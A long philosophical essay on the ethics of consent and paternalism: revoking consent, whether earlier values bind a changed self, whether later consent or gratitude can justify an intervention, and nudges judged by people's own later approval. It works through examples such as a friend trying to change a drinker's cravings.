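This may not give enough weight to the earlier request. Sun admits that viewers feel less angry with Clayton once they know what Jessica had asked for. The family would also be more to blame if their relative had always said, "Never take me there." A withdrawn request may no longer give permission, but it is still evidence of what the person values.

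Sun ends with the worry that, if she is right, people can't ask for help to do what they can't make themselves do. She replies partly that there is something undesirable about leaving others to carry out one's will, and that Jessica really wanted to jump, not to be pushed. This reply is less convincing when someone asks for help changing a desire. People do sometimes make themselves jump, but nobody stops craving gin just by deciding to, so a drinker who asks for help with the craving isn't delegating something they could simply do themselves.

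### Changing desires without touching the body

Sun limits her argument to the body and allows that consent about property can be irrevocable, as when someone gives a present. Her argument clearly covers a drug that reduces craving. But a friend could also try to change what the drinker wants by arguing with them every evening and filling their weekends with people who don't drink. Suppose the drinker agreed to a month of this but asks the friend to stop after a week.

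The argument from bodily integrity doesn't cover this case. Someone could extend it by saying that people's wants deserve at least as much protection as their bodies. But Sun relies on how it feels to have one's body under threat, and a person may not feel a gradual change in what they want. The extended argument would protect a drinker who notices the friend's efforts and hates them, but not one who notices nothing, who is arguably in more danger.

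Her argument from information extends more easily, since people are often bad at predicting what they will want. So does Dougherty's explanation. He describes the morality of consent as risk-averse, because we care more about keeping others out of the intimate areas of our lives than about making sure they have access whenever we want them to. What someone wants is surely one of those areas. The friend should therefore stop when the drinker says so, whether or not the method touches the body. The friend can still decline a glass of wine or say what they think of drinking, because neither ever required the drinker's consent.

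### Can earlier values bind someone whose values have changed?

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

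Parfit compares this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds judgment. But most of us think that people whose judgment is clear can always release others from promises made to them. The Russian's judgment is clear, so if his wife shares that view, she can refuse him only if she thinks he isn't the man she made the promise to. Parfit finds this understandable. On what he calls the Complex View, being the same person over time consists in continuities of body and mind, such as memory, character and intention, which come in degrees.

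Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young socialist had no right to sign away the older man's land. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that if the change in her husband is like a death, she is now his widow.

The same problem arises with a request to change a desire. If treatment produces a different person, the drinker has asked a friend to decide what someone else will want. If the drinker remains the same person, they are entitled to change their mind. Either way, dividing a life into separate selves does not give the earlier self authority over the later one.

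Dementia is a harder case, because people who have it may lose their old values without reconsidering them. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986; not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about paternalism) argues that their earlier decisions can still govern how others treat them, a principle he calls precedent autonomy. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. People with serious dementia have lost that ability, so he gives authority to the decisions they made while they had it. He rejects the view that we respect people's choices only because they know their own interests best, since we let people smoke even when they themselves think they shouldn't.

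Dworkin illustrates the idea with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. If he pleads for blood while competent, doctors should give it to him, because he is making a fresh decision, even if a weak-willed one. But if he pleads for it when an accident has deranged him, and he would recover and be appalled to learn he had received blood, giving it to him would violate his autonomy.

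Dworkin accepts that his position has "austere consequences" for dementia. On his view, if a patient signed a refusal of life-prolonging treatment and now begs to live, respect for autonomy requires denying the plea. He allows that we may be unable to do this, or may have other good reasons not to. Sun thinks it would be wrong to let such a patient die.

Franklin-Hall discusses less drastic cases in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024). He asks only what is in the person's interests, which may not settle what others should do. In one case, Ms. Bell used to care about keeping heirlooms in the family, but she now has relatively advanced dementia and takes real joy in giving them to neighbors. Franklin-Hall thinks that both her old value and her new pleasure can matter. In his view, people have the authority to give up a value only if they can still understand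 what they used to value and why. If Ms. Bell can't, she has lost her old value without revising it.

By that standard, the Russian's old socialism doesn't bind him, because he understands it and has rejected it. The Subtle Sirens case is harder to classify. Ulysses still understands why he wanted to go home, but the song hasn't given him any reason to want that less. Franklin-Hall holds that people usually aren't warranted in dropping a long-held value without good reason, which gives some support to the 27 who would have kept Ulysses tied up.

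### When the treatment removes the objection

Tying Ulysses to the mast doesn't change what he wants, so he can keep objecting until the song ends. Likewise, a drinker whose wine is locked in a cupboard can demand the key every Friday for years. But if a treatment succeeds in removing the craving, it also removes the main reason for objecting to the treatment. A former drinker might still resent the change for other reasons, such as losing touch with old drinking companions, but the right to revoke consent is useful mainly while the treatment is under way.

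Suppose a treatment takes four weeks, and in the first week the drinker says they want their old evenings back. If the helper carries on, the drinker may well have stopped protesting by the third week. That wouldn't be renewed consent, because the change they were protesting about would have ended the protest. The helper should stop as soon as the drinker objects and ask again later.

A drinker on daily tablets can stop treatment by skipping the next one, but someone who has had an operation, or an injection that works for a month, can't undo it if they object the next day. Their consent is irrevocable in practice, whether or not they have a moral right to revoke it, so they need to know more beforehand than someone starting on tablets. Where there is a choice, the helper can begin with a treatment that wears off, wait until the craving has returned, and then ask whether the drinker wants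 to continue.

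## Can later consent make an earlier intervention permissible?

Suppose the friend locks the cupboard on Friday without the drinker's permission, and the drinker spends the evening shouting about it. On Saturday the drinker says, "Fine. No hard feelings." The remark changes something between them, and Rosemary Carter argued that consent given on Saturday can even settle whether the friend was entitled to lock the cupboard on Friday.

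### Carter's conditions

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, starts from the problem that a paternalistic act seems to violate a person's right to non-interference. She asks when it doesn't, and builds her answer on consent that people actually give. A critical reply, Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes the core of that answer, which is that the person must meet one of two conditions:

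1. Before the interference, they explicitly consent to it.
2. After the interference, they explicitly consent to it, or they are disposed to consent if someone asks them or gives them a relevant piece of information.

Carter adds that the interference must not itself have caused the later consent, as it would if the friend had brainwashed the drinker.

Carter treats the right to non-interference as something its owner can give away, or "alienate". Someone who has given away an umbrella can't complain when the new owner walks off with it. In the same way, a drinker who consents to the friend locking the cupboard gives up the right to have it left alone, so the friend violates no right by locking it. She thinks a person can give up the right after the event as well as before it.

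Carter's condition includes being disposed to consent, which matters in practice because few people are ever formally asked about what someone did for their own good. The drinker may never find out who locked the cupboard. The condition still justifies the friend if the drinker would consent when asked, or after learning that their daughter had a recital at nine the next morning. The case is less clear if the drinker would consent only after months of lectures about liver disease. The more information the condition allows, the closer it comes to hypothetical consent, which Carter meant to avoid.

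The friend has to act on Friday, before anyone knows what the drinker will say. According to Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, Carter suggests asking whether the interference fits the person's "permanent aims and preferences". By that test, the friend has better grounds for interfering with a drinker who has tried to stop every January for ten years than with one who has never mentioned stopping. Phipps-Morgan objects that nobody can guarantee that an aim is permanent, whereas the person can say now what they choose. That objection seems fair when the drinker is standing in the kitchen asking for the key.

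### Can anyone give up a right after someone has infringed it?

Van De Veer thinks Carter has the timing wrong, because a person who can give up a right keeps it until they do so. The drinker therefore still had the right on Friday night, and the friend infringed it. He finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how anything the drinker does on Saturday could remove a right they held on Friday, and asks whether Carter's view requires causes that work backward in time.

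Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, reports the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff's related point that a theft remains a theft even if the owner later approves, because approval can't turn it into borrowing. Gunderson adds that this matters because people rely on their rights to keep others out, and a right to refuse medical treatment would offer little protection if a doctor could treat a patient first and see afterwards whether the patient agreed.

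Chwang answers with a different account of consent. He holds that consenting to an act means not minding it, which he defines as giving up the right to press charges or demand compensation. The person needn't want the act or feel pleased about it. For example, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and only then asked permission. Chwang had no desire for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind, and said so. There is nothing mysterious about having that attitude after the event. Chwang wonders whether to call it forgiveness, but he isn't sure, since some people think one could forgive a treacherous brother and still sue him.

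Chwang thinks critics have found it easy to reject appeals to later consent because they assume that such consent means gratitude. In a later book, Van De Veer imagines a gang that knocks out a passenger about to board a plane. The plane explodes and kills everyone on it. The passenger is grateful to have missed the flight, but the attack was still wrong. Chwang agrees, and explains that the passenger can be grateful and still want compensation for the attack, in which case they never consented to it. The same goes for the owner of the bag with the scorpion in it.

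Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, also separates consent from being glad, although he is skeptical of later consent. He imagines that his wife leaves him heartbroken and that he then marries someone he adores even more. He would admit that his first wife did him a favor. But if the division of their property depended on whether he had consented to the separation, she couldn't use his present happiness to show that he had.

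Chwang's account shows that people can have the right attitude afterwards, but he still has to explain how that attitude could affect what someone was allowed to do earlier. His comparison to a bank loan doesn't help him much. He says a person has the power to borrow money today because they will repay it later with interest. But a borrower who later defaults still got the loan, because the bank lent on its expectation of repayment. Chwang says in a note that one can analyze the example this way. It would then show that a prediction of consent can matter on Friday, not that Saturday's consent can.

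*Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) argues that people who act without recognizing that someone has consented still violate their duty to that person. If that is right, the friend seems to have violated a duty to the drinker whatever the drinker says on Saturday, because on Friday there was no consent to recognize. Chwang could reply that the friend recognized how likely later consent was, but most of us wouldn't accept that defense from someone who had borrowed our car without asking.

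### The symmetry strategy

Chwang answers most of the other objections by arguing that they also apply to consent given beforehand. Since everyone agrees that prior consent can make an act permissible, he reasons, these objections can't be a reason to reject later consent.

Chwang applies this to an objection from the philosopher Peter Gardner, who points out that adults often remember childhood too fondly. They forget how miserable the restrictions were and so approve of them too easily. Chwang replies that people are also too optimistic about the future, and agree to things without thinking about the drawbacks. This seems to give us a reason to distrust badly informed consent, whether it comes before or after the intervention.

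#### What if the person dies first?

Van De Veer objects that lightning or a car might kill the person before they consent. Whether the interference was permissible would then depend on luck.

Husak has a similar example. Four-year-old Billy won't eat his vegetables, so his father withholds ice cream until he does, and Billy protests loudly. If a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to understand why he should eat vegetables, nobody should conclude that his father acted wrongly. This is a problem for Carter, who claims that her condition is necessary for justified paternalism as well as sufficient. Counting a disposition to consent as consent doesn't solve the problem, because at four Billy was disposed to protest.

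Chwang replies that we can judge an act either by the facts, including how things turn out, or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. John Davis's *Precedent Autonomy and Subsequent Consent* (2004), a more limited defense of later consent, relies on the same distinction. Chwang applies it to a surgeon whose patient has refused an operation, but who has been convinced by malicious meddlers that the patient agreed. Judged by the facts, the surgeon operates without consent, so bad luck can also leave someone who relies on prior consent without it. Judged by reasonable expectations, the surgeon does nothing wrong, but then neither does someone who had every reason to expect later consent and didn't get it because of a lightning bolt. Van De Veer's objection works only if we judge the surgeon by expectations and the other person by the facts.

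This answers the complaint about luck, but the two cases differ in another way. The surgeon is mistaken about something that has already happened and could have gone back to the patient and asked, while a friend who acts on a guess about what the drinker will say next month has nothing to check. Chwang accepts that later consent may be harder to predict, and says that in many cases the expectation won't be strong enough to act on.

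He also concedes that if we judge by expectations, then "strictly speaking, consent conveys no power at all", because the justified expectation of consent is what makes the intervention permissible. What the drinker says on Saturday then makes no difference to whether the friend acted rightly on Friday. Husak reaches the same conclusion more directly. Billy's father has to decide at the dinner table, so a test that depends on what Billy will think in twenty years is no use to him. Husak thinks even a perfect forecast wouldn't help, because Billy's father would still have been right about the vegetables if Billy grew up stubborn or stupid and never saw the point.

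#### What if the person changes their mind again?

Kasachkoff asks how we should judge an act that someone is at first grateful for and later regrets. Can they change our verdict every time they change their mind? A drinker might stop objecting to a friend's intervention at forty, resent it at fifty, and no longer mind it at sixty. It would be odd if the friend's act went from right to wrong and back again.

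Chwang replies that people also waver before an intervention, so believers in prior consent have to deal with wavering too. He gives three reasons why they can't just go by the last thing the person said before the act. First, someone could in principle alternate between yes and no at shorter and shorter intervals, so that there was no last answer. Second, a sober refusal yesterday may deserve more weight than a drunken yes a moment ago. Third, a defender of later consent could offer a matching rule, which is to go by the first thing the person says afterwards.

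Chwang doesn't claim to know the right rule. Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher, would follow whichever decision was most voluntary. Chwang tests this rule on a creature that has always enjoyed wearing its red hat. For just five minutes, it becomes unusually lucid, decides that the hat is demeaning, and orders you never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang has no strong intuition about whether you should take the hat away.

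Consent before and consent after are less symmetrical here than Chwang suggests. If someone wavers before an operation, the question is settled when the operation starts, because the surgeon either has permission at that point or doesn't. Afterwards, the person can keep changing their mind for the rest of their life. A rule that counted only their first response would fix a date, but someone's first response to having their drinks cupboard locked is likely to be angry. The consent a helper hopes for usually comes months later, when the person has had time to think, and they can still change their mind after that.

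#### Sexual consent

Chwang considers a Don Juan who has sex with women who refuse him, because he has good reason to believe they always change their minds afterwards. That is rape, whatever they later say. Chwang points out that if a woman agrees to sex in advance but refuses at the time, going ahead is also rape, yet nobody concludes that prior consent never counts. His explanation is that in matters as intimate as sex, a refusal often outweighs consent given at some other time. In ordinary business, a refusal may count for less. If he agrees to sell his Beatles albums for $50 and changes his mind the next day, the law needn't protect his change of mind as strongly.

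He also suggests that Don Juan was "arguably" permitted after all if the woman didn't welcome the encounter but didn't mind it afterwards. If his theory implies this, that is a reason to doubt the theory.

The explanation about intimate matters is better, but a person's wants are intimate too, so it limits how far later consent can justify changing them. If the drinker says no to naltrexone and the friend slips it into their coffee anyway, then under Chwang's own rule the refusal seems to outweigh whatever the drinker says in the spring.

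Critics can also use the symmetry strategy against him. Dougherty and Sun argue that a refusal at the time of the intervention generally defeats consent given earlier. If later consent is just like prior consent, such a refusal should generally defeat later consent too. Later consent could then make an intervention permissible only if the person had not refused it, for example because they were unconscious or there was no time to ask.

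### The surgeon who guessed right

Sun tests Chwang's theory with the case of a man who has broken his nose and agrees to an operation to get it working again. The surgeon offers to do cosmetic work at the same time, and the patient clearly refuses. The surgeon is very good at predicting who will be happy with the results of plastic surgery, and does the cosmetic work anyway. When the patient wakes up, he loves his new nose. He might even say he would have consented if he had known how it would look, and he has no intention of pressing charges.

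Sun thinks the surgeon has seriously wronged the patient. Carter's conditions, at least as Van De Veer quotes them, suggest otherwise, since the patient is disposed to consent now that he has relevant information from looking in the mirror. Chwang can say that loving the nose isn't the same as consenting to the surgery, but the patient has also given up pressing charges, which is what Chwang says consent requires.

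Sun's second version removes the complication of the patient's delight. He wakes up upset, though not upset enough to press charges. After a few years his anger fades and he no longer minds. Sun takes Chwang's view to imply that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which she finds implausible.

Chwang partly answers this version in a note, where he distinguishes not minding an act from having no attitude toward it. On his account, not minding requires the person to consider what happened and decide to let it go, so fading anger alone isn't later consent. A man who has simply stopped thinking about his nose hasn't made that decision, and neither has a man who would still like to sue but can't face dealing with lawyers.

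But the example is easy to repair. Suppose the patient thinks it over one evening and writes to the surgeon, "I don't mind what you did, and I won't be making a claim." That letter meets every requirement Chwang sets, yet operating on someone who had said no still seems wrong. Chwang could treat surgery as he treats sex, and let the refusal outweigh the letter. That would give the right verdict, but his theory would then cover little beyond citations, record albums and perhaps cupboards.

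To find where the theory goes wrong, it helps to set out the argument in steps:

1. Consenting to an act consists in giving up any claim to compensation for it.
2. A person can do this after the act as well as before.
3. Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it.
4. So a person can make an act permissible after it has happened.

A case that doesn't involve later consent shows that the first premise is false. A patient might tell his surgeon before an operation, "Don't change the shape of my nose. If you do, I won't sue you, because I never sue anyone." He would have given up any claim to compensation, but he would not have consented to the change.

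Chwang could strengthen the premise by saying that consent releases the other person from a duty not to act. That is closer to the ordinary meaning of permission, but it makes the second premise false. Once the surgeon has reshaped the nose, the patient can no longer release him from the duty to leave it alone, because he has already violated that duty. He may now have a duty to apologize or pay compensation, and the patient can release him from that.

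The same distinction applies to gifts and forgiven loans. If someone gives a friend $50 as a present, the friend never owes them anything. If they lend the $50 and say "forget it" a year later, the friend owed them $50 until then. The friend ends up with the same amount of money either way, but that doesn't mean the loan was a present all along.

### What Saturday's remark can do

If the drinker says on Saturday that they don't mind, the friend might draw any of three conclusions, and they need different support.

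The drinker's later consent can't make it right for the friend to have locked the cupboard, because the friend had no permission on Friday and nobody can supply it retroactively. Carter claims that later consent can do this, as does Chwang when he judges acts by how things turn out. Their view also conflicts with what we think about people who never come to approve of an interference. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses someone who condemns their rescuers after being pulled back from an unsafe bridge. The condemnation makes any further interference wrong, but the rescuers were still justified if they didn't know that the person would object. It is hard to see why later approval should make an interference right if later blame can't make a rescue wrong.

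A more modest conclusion is that the friend could reasonably expect the drinker's consent, and that this made it reasonable to act. Chwang has a better case for this conclusion. He borrows an example from John Stuart Mill, who says an officer may seize a person about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time for a warning. Chwang thinks the officer can rely on the consent the person will give on learning about the bridge. That is plausible, but mainly because the officer can assume the person doesn't want to fall in the river. The expected consent is evidence of something the person already wants.

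The friend in the kitchen has a weaker case than the officer, because there is plenty of time to ask the drinker. If the friend doesn't ask because the answer might be no, they seem to be avoiding a refusal rather than predicting consent. And if the drinker has already refused, the friend is setting aside that refusal in favor of consent the drinker might give later. In earlier work that Phipps-Morgan quotes, Husak similarly argues that acting on a belief that someone will consent, however reasonable, may still violate their autonomy, because autonomous people sometimes make choices nobody could reasonably have expected.

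Someone who says "they'll agree in the end" may really mean that the interference will do the person good. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, argues that this is true of most such appeals to consent. He thinks consent-based arguments for restricting people's voluntary choices for their own good tend to be incoherent or lack moral force, and the few that avoid both problems ultimately depend on beneficence. He would prefer policymakers to openly weigh the benefit against the loss of liberty.

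Husak's account of Billy and the ice cream shows what open weighing might look like. The interference is small, health is obviously worth having, and withholding dessert will probably work. Billy is badly placed to decide for himself, and his father is the right person to decide for him. Husak doesn't insist on all five points, and has doubts about the last. The friend who locks the cupboard can also claim that the interference is small and that health is worth having, and perhaps that the lock will probably work. But the drinker is an adult, and the friend isn't their parent. Secretly treating the drinker's craving would be harder to defend, because it is a much larger interference than a lock.

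The friend might instead conclude only that the matter is closed. This is true only of the drinker's own complaint, which the drinker has given up and shouldn't bring up again. It fits Gunderson's view that so-called subsequent consent is really something like forgiveness or approval. If Sun's patient forgives his surgeon, the hospital still has a reason to discipline someone who performs operations that patients have refused.

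Dropping a complaint about Friday also doesn't give the friend permission to do the same thing next week. The drinker can give that permission by saying, "And lock it next Friday too," which is ordinary prior consent.

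## What does later gratitude show when the intervention produced it?

Suppose a friend locks the drinks cupboard on Friday, and on Saturday the drinker calls it a good idea. The drinker is judging the lock by much the same values as before, and those values didn't come from the lock. Now suppose the friend instead spends a year secretly putting a drug in the drinker's coffee. The drug removes the craving, along with most of the drinker's fondness for long dinners with wine. If the drinker finds out and thanks the friend, they are judging the drugging by values that the drug has changed.

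Rosemary Carter refused to count later consent that the interference itself had caused, as brainwashing would. Taken literally, her rule excludes far too much. A woman may be glad that her parents made her learn to read partly because of the books she has read since. If her parents' insistence caused her approval, Carter's rule excludes it along with the approval of someone who was brainwashed.

### Upbringing and brainwashing

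Chwang, who defends later consent, illustrates this difficulty with a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting afterwards to whatever he did to them. He also discusses religious cults, whose members raise children to approve of the restrictions placed on them. He credits Haley Richmond, who writes on the philosophy of education, with pointing out that ordinary parents do something similar when they restrict their children and teach them the values that later make the restrictions look sensible.

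Chwang first treats brainwashing as a case of someone changing their mind, and says that their earlier opinion surely counts for more. That covers the bystanders but not children, in the cult or outside it, who never had an earlier opinion. So he turns to how the approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's rational processes, whereas a pedestrian dragged off an unsafe bridge still has to think about whether they mind. He adds that advance consent produced by brainwashing would be just as worthless, so the problem isn't peculiar to later consent. He leaves it to others to work out which ways of producing approval are legitimate.

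Bypassing someone's reason can't be the whole difference. Parents use praise and repetition to teach a two-year-old to share, long before the child can follow an argument for sharing. Naltrexone acts on a drinker's opioid receptors, not their reasoning, even when the drinker has asked for it.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses a case from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist considers using shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with a different one. Rawls thought the patient's later approval was irrelevant to whether the treatment was permissible. Howard sees why, because the psychiatrist would justify the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, when the treatment itself is what will make the patient glad. That explains the approval but doesn't justify the treatment. Still, Howard thinks Rawls moves too quickly, because every value has some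 cause. If the patient has developed new values over time and can defend them without mentioning the treatment, the approval is more than an effect of the treatment.

This works against a crude implant. A skilled indoctrinator supplies the reasons too, and plenty of converts can argue for hours.

An outsider might do better to ask whether the person could have failed to be thankful. Gerald Dworkin called parental restriction a wager, and parents sometimes lose it. Some adults, for example, still resent their childhood piano lessons. If a hypothetical treatment leaves 80 percent of the people it helps thankful, and 20 percent of the people it harms, one person's thanks multiply the odds that it helped them by four. If it leaves 95 percent of both groups thankful, the thanks don't change the odds. Anyone who treats approval as proof of good work, including a developer who trains an AI system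 on approval, needs to know how often people would approve of a bad result.

On this view, upbringing and brainwashing differ by degree. Parents who send their children to school with other people's children and let them read what they like run a real risk that the children will later disapprove of their upbringing. A sect that isolates its children runs a smaller risk, so their gratitude is weaker evidence. The calculation still needs a standard of help and harm that doesn't depend on the thanks. Such a standard is easy to find for a broken leg, but much harder to find when the treatment has changed what the person cares about.

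### "I'll be glad I did it"

When deciding what to do, people also predict whether they will be glad they did it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) examines several arguments of the form "If I do this, I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it."

- *The paper.* Harman can work on a paper tonight or go to a movie. If she works, she will be glad tomorrow.
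- *The deaf child.* Parents can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve. If they don't, deafness will shape his character and friendships. They will love the person he becomes and be glad they made that choice.
- *The teenage mother.* A fourteen-year-old is thinking of conceiving a child. If she does, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited.
- *The army.* Someone who doesn't mind being lazy, and likes challenging authority, could join the reserves in peacetime. The army would make them tougher and more respectful, and they would come to value the change.

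The first and third arguments have the same form, but the first looks sensible and the third looks terrible. Harman sets aside cases in which the later gladness would be a mistake. In one, a drug leads people to make disastrous choices and feel happy about having taken it. In another, misleading evidence persuades an explorer that an expedition was worth the expense. The teenage mother's gladness is different. She may see that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that her child exists.

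Harman thinks these arguments tempt us because we assume a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should now prefer that something be true if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or evaluate them.

A parallel principle for beliefs has some appeal. If I know that tomorrow, with no worse evidence, I will reasonably think it likely to rain on Sunday, I should probably think so today. Beliefs aim at the truth, and the truth about Sunday doesn't depend on when I form my opinion. Preferences have no such fixed target, since they can reasonably depend on whom a person loves, and that changes. Harman's case against the principle goes roughly like this:

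1. After the birth, the mother reasonably prefers that this child exist, even if she knows that waiting would have been better.
2. Her love for the child is what makes the preference reasonable.
3. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love.
4. So the preference isn't yet reasonable, although she can predict that it will be.
5. So a reasonable later preference, even a predictable one, may give her no reason to choose that way now.

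The girl would be glad either way, because if she waits until her twenties and has a different child, she will be glad she waited. Harman also rejects the inference that she can't go wrong, since conceiving at fourteen would still be unreasonable. The girl also can't choose by asking which course would leave her *more* glad. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she didn't have the child, she would be mildly glad to have been prudent, but if she did, she would find the thought of that child's not existing unbearable.

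The deafness example is the most disputed. Harman believes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard does not share this belief and points out that many deaf people would deny it. Harman's objection to Reflection for Desires assumes only the weaker claim that the parents aren't *required* to prefer leaving the child deaf. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) adapts her argument to a case that avoids the dispute. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, but the danger will have passed in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but that future gladness is a bad reason to conceive now.

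The army is the closest comparison for anyone who wants to change another person's desires. The recruit's later gladness comes from traits that the army produced, including respect for the kind of authority that produced them, rather than from loving somebody new. Harman admits that the argument for enlisting because one will be glad of it may seem like good reasoning, but she thinks it fails for the same reason as the others. If toughness and self-reliance are worth having, the recruit may be right to be glad, but then their worth is the reason to enlist, and the predicted gladness adds nothing to it.

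Harman thinks later gladness can be a sign of something else that matters. In her example, working on the paper will make things better, which explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad. She lists four circumstances in which the sign is unreliable: the gladness would be unreasonable, would rest on misleading evidence, would arise from love for someone, or would arise because the person can't identify with who they would otherwise have been. A drinker who has lost every trace of the craving may well be in the last position, unable to understand the person who loved those long dinners.

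Howard objects that this leaves predicted gladness useful only for mundane matters such as getting a child to bed. Parents often can't tell what would be best, and asking how their child will come to see things is one of the few methods they have. Howard proposes predicting the person's attitude to every option. An intervention can be justified if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted its absence.

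One of Howard's examples is an old circus clown who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The son's approval can't justify this, and Howard suggests a reason that even a father who loves clowning could accept. Breaking the boy's legs limits the lives open to him. People often adapt to having fewer options by coming to like those that remain, so the father can't tell whether his son's future gladness is just resignation. If he leaves the boy alone, the boy will be glad of that too, and the father won't have the same reason to suspect resignation.

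Comparing the options helps with some drinkers more than others. Someone who has hated the craving for years would probably be glad to lose it and sorry to keep it. But a drinker who enjoys wine and has never thought of stopping might be content either way, and then the comparison doesn't help us choose. Howard warns that the options aren't equally good just because the drinker would be glad of either, so we have to decide on other grounds.

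### Being unable to regret it

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace wrote a book about how we view what we can no longer affect. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he says the book's main subjects are regret and its positive counterpart, affirmation. *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books describes one of his examples, a child born to a young girl, which is similar to the example in Harman's argument.

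Harman says that the mother may reasonably prefer things as they are, but Wallace thinks her attachment *commits* her to more than that. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The View from Here* describes what he calls the "affirmation dynamic", in which people who affirm their present lives are committed to affirming the past conditions that were necessary for them. They can therefore be unable to regret something they did while still believing that it was unjustified when they did it.

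Suppose the drinker whose friend drugged their coffee took up swimming in their newly free evenings and met their future spouse at the pool. Without the drug, the marriage wouldn't have happened. If Wallace is right, the drinker can't wholeheartedly affirm the marriage and also regret the drugging. They might sincerely tell the friend, "I can't wish you hadn't." That remark is mostly about the marriage, and it would be just as true if the friend had acted out of spite.

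The commitment may not be as tight as Wallace believes. People can be glad of their marriage and still wish it had begun differently, say with a chance meeting at a bus stop. But even a weaker version of his point affects how to interpret late thanks. A helper might prefer to wait ten years for a verdict, so that the person has time to reflect. By then the person will also have friends, a job and perhaps children that they wouldn't otherwise have had, and each of these makes the intervention harder to regret, whatever it was like.

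The helper therefore has a reason to ask the drinker a narrower question than "Are you glad?", such as whether the drugging would have been acceptable if the marriage had never happened. On Wallace's view, the drinker could be glad and still answer no.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Appeals to later gladness also appear in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that their nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein admits that the phrase leaves open whether people should judge before the nudge or after it. The timing often makes no difference. A heart patient who means to take his pills but forgets would welcome text reminders from his doctor both before they started and afterwards.

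The difficulty begins when people have no earlier preference, or when the nudge replaces it. Sunstein describes a woman whose default health plan is cheap, with limited coverage. She likes it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, her default is an expensive, comprehensive plan, and she likes that just as much. In another of his examples, a patient who is unsure about an operation has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses the opposite. Sunstein supposes that the patient will agree he is better off in either case.

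Sunstein concludes that somebody has to judge directly which outcome is better for these people. He thinks the test is still useful because it rules out results that people end up disliking. But he is uneasy about it, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero would approve of what the state did to him because it has tortured him into loving Big Brother.

In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes a reply by Robert Sugden, who thinks Sunstein is wrong to suppose that nudges change preferences. If the doctor has not changed the patient's preferences but only drawn his attention to the benefits of the operation, a conversation about the risks might draw it away again. His contentment would then depend on which conversation he had last, which makes it even weaker evidence than contentment that came from a lasting change of values.

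L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values or core preferences, as becoming a parent often does. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. But becoming a vampire might make anyone love being one, so hearing this from many vampires may add little to hearing it from one. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they were recommending a restaurant.

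Paul and Sunstein have applied this worry to the test. As Pettigrew explains it, a government might nudge a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting. He bonds with the child, his values change as everyone expected, and he is glad, so the nudge passes. On Pettigrew's reading, the test depends on what people would say after a nudge if they had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational biases. Idealizing the new father in this way doesn't help, because it removes his mistakes and loving his child isn't one of them. Paul and Sunstein (2025) restate the problem in *As Judged by Themselves*, saying that the test is indeterminate for transformative experiences because people might be happy with their choices either way. They suggest that criteria of welfare may decide such cases, although there are serious questions about whether the two lives are comparable at all.

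Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, think that relying on approval after the fact justifies a stronger paternalism than Thaler and Sunstein set out to defend. They discuss a proposal to use smaller plates in cafeterias, on the theory that large plates create an optical illusion that leads people to take too much food. The proposal's supporters reported that customers were as satisfied as before. Fabian and Dold reply that diners also judge from the size of a plate how much it is normal to eat, so the smaller one may introduce a bias where there was none. The customers' satisfaction doesn't show whether the smaller plates corrected a bias or introduced one.

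They would look instead for what they call agentic preferences, which people form by trying to become someone and noticing how it goes. A would-be astronaut who keeps skipping the gym but loves astrochemistry may find that a research job suits her better. These preferences are fairly stable and have been tested by experience, which is a good reason to trust them. Part of what is wrong with the drugged coffee is that the drinker never tried sobriety and found that it suited them. Years of contented sobriety afterwards might partly make up for that, but the drinker would be testing only the life the friend had picked.

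### Weighing the old values against the new

Asking people both before and after the change would rule out nudging the man who prefers to remain childless, because he would object beforehand. Pettigrew thinks this test isn't enough. He imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. Parenthood would make them gloomier about everything, so they would then value being a parent at 12 and being childless at 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after, yet adopting would exchange a life they value highly for one they hardly value.

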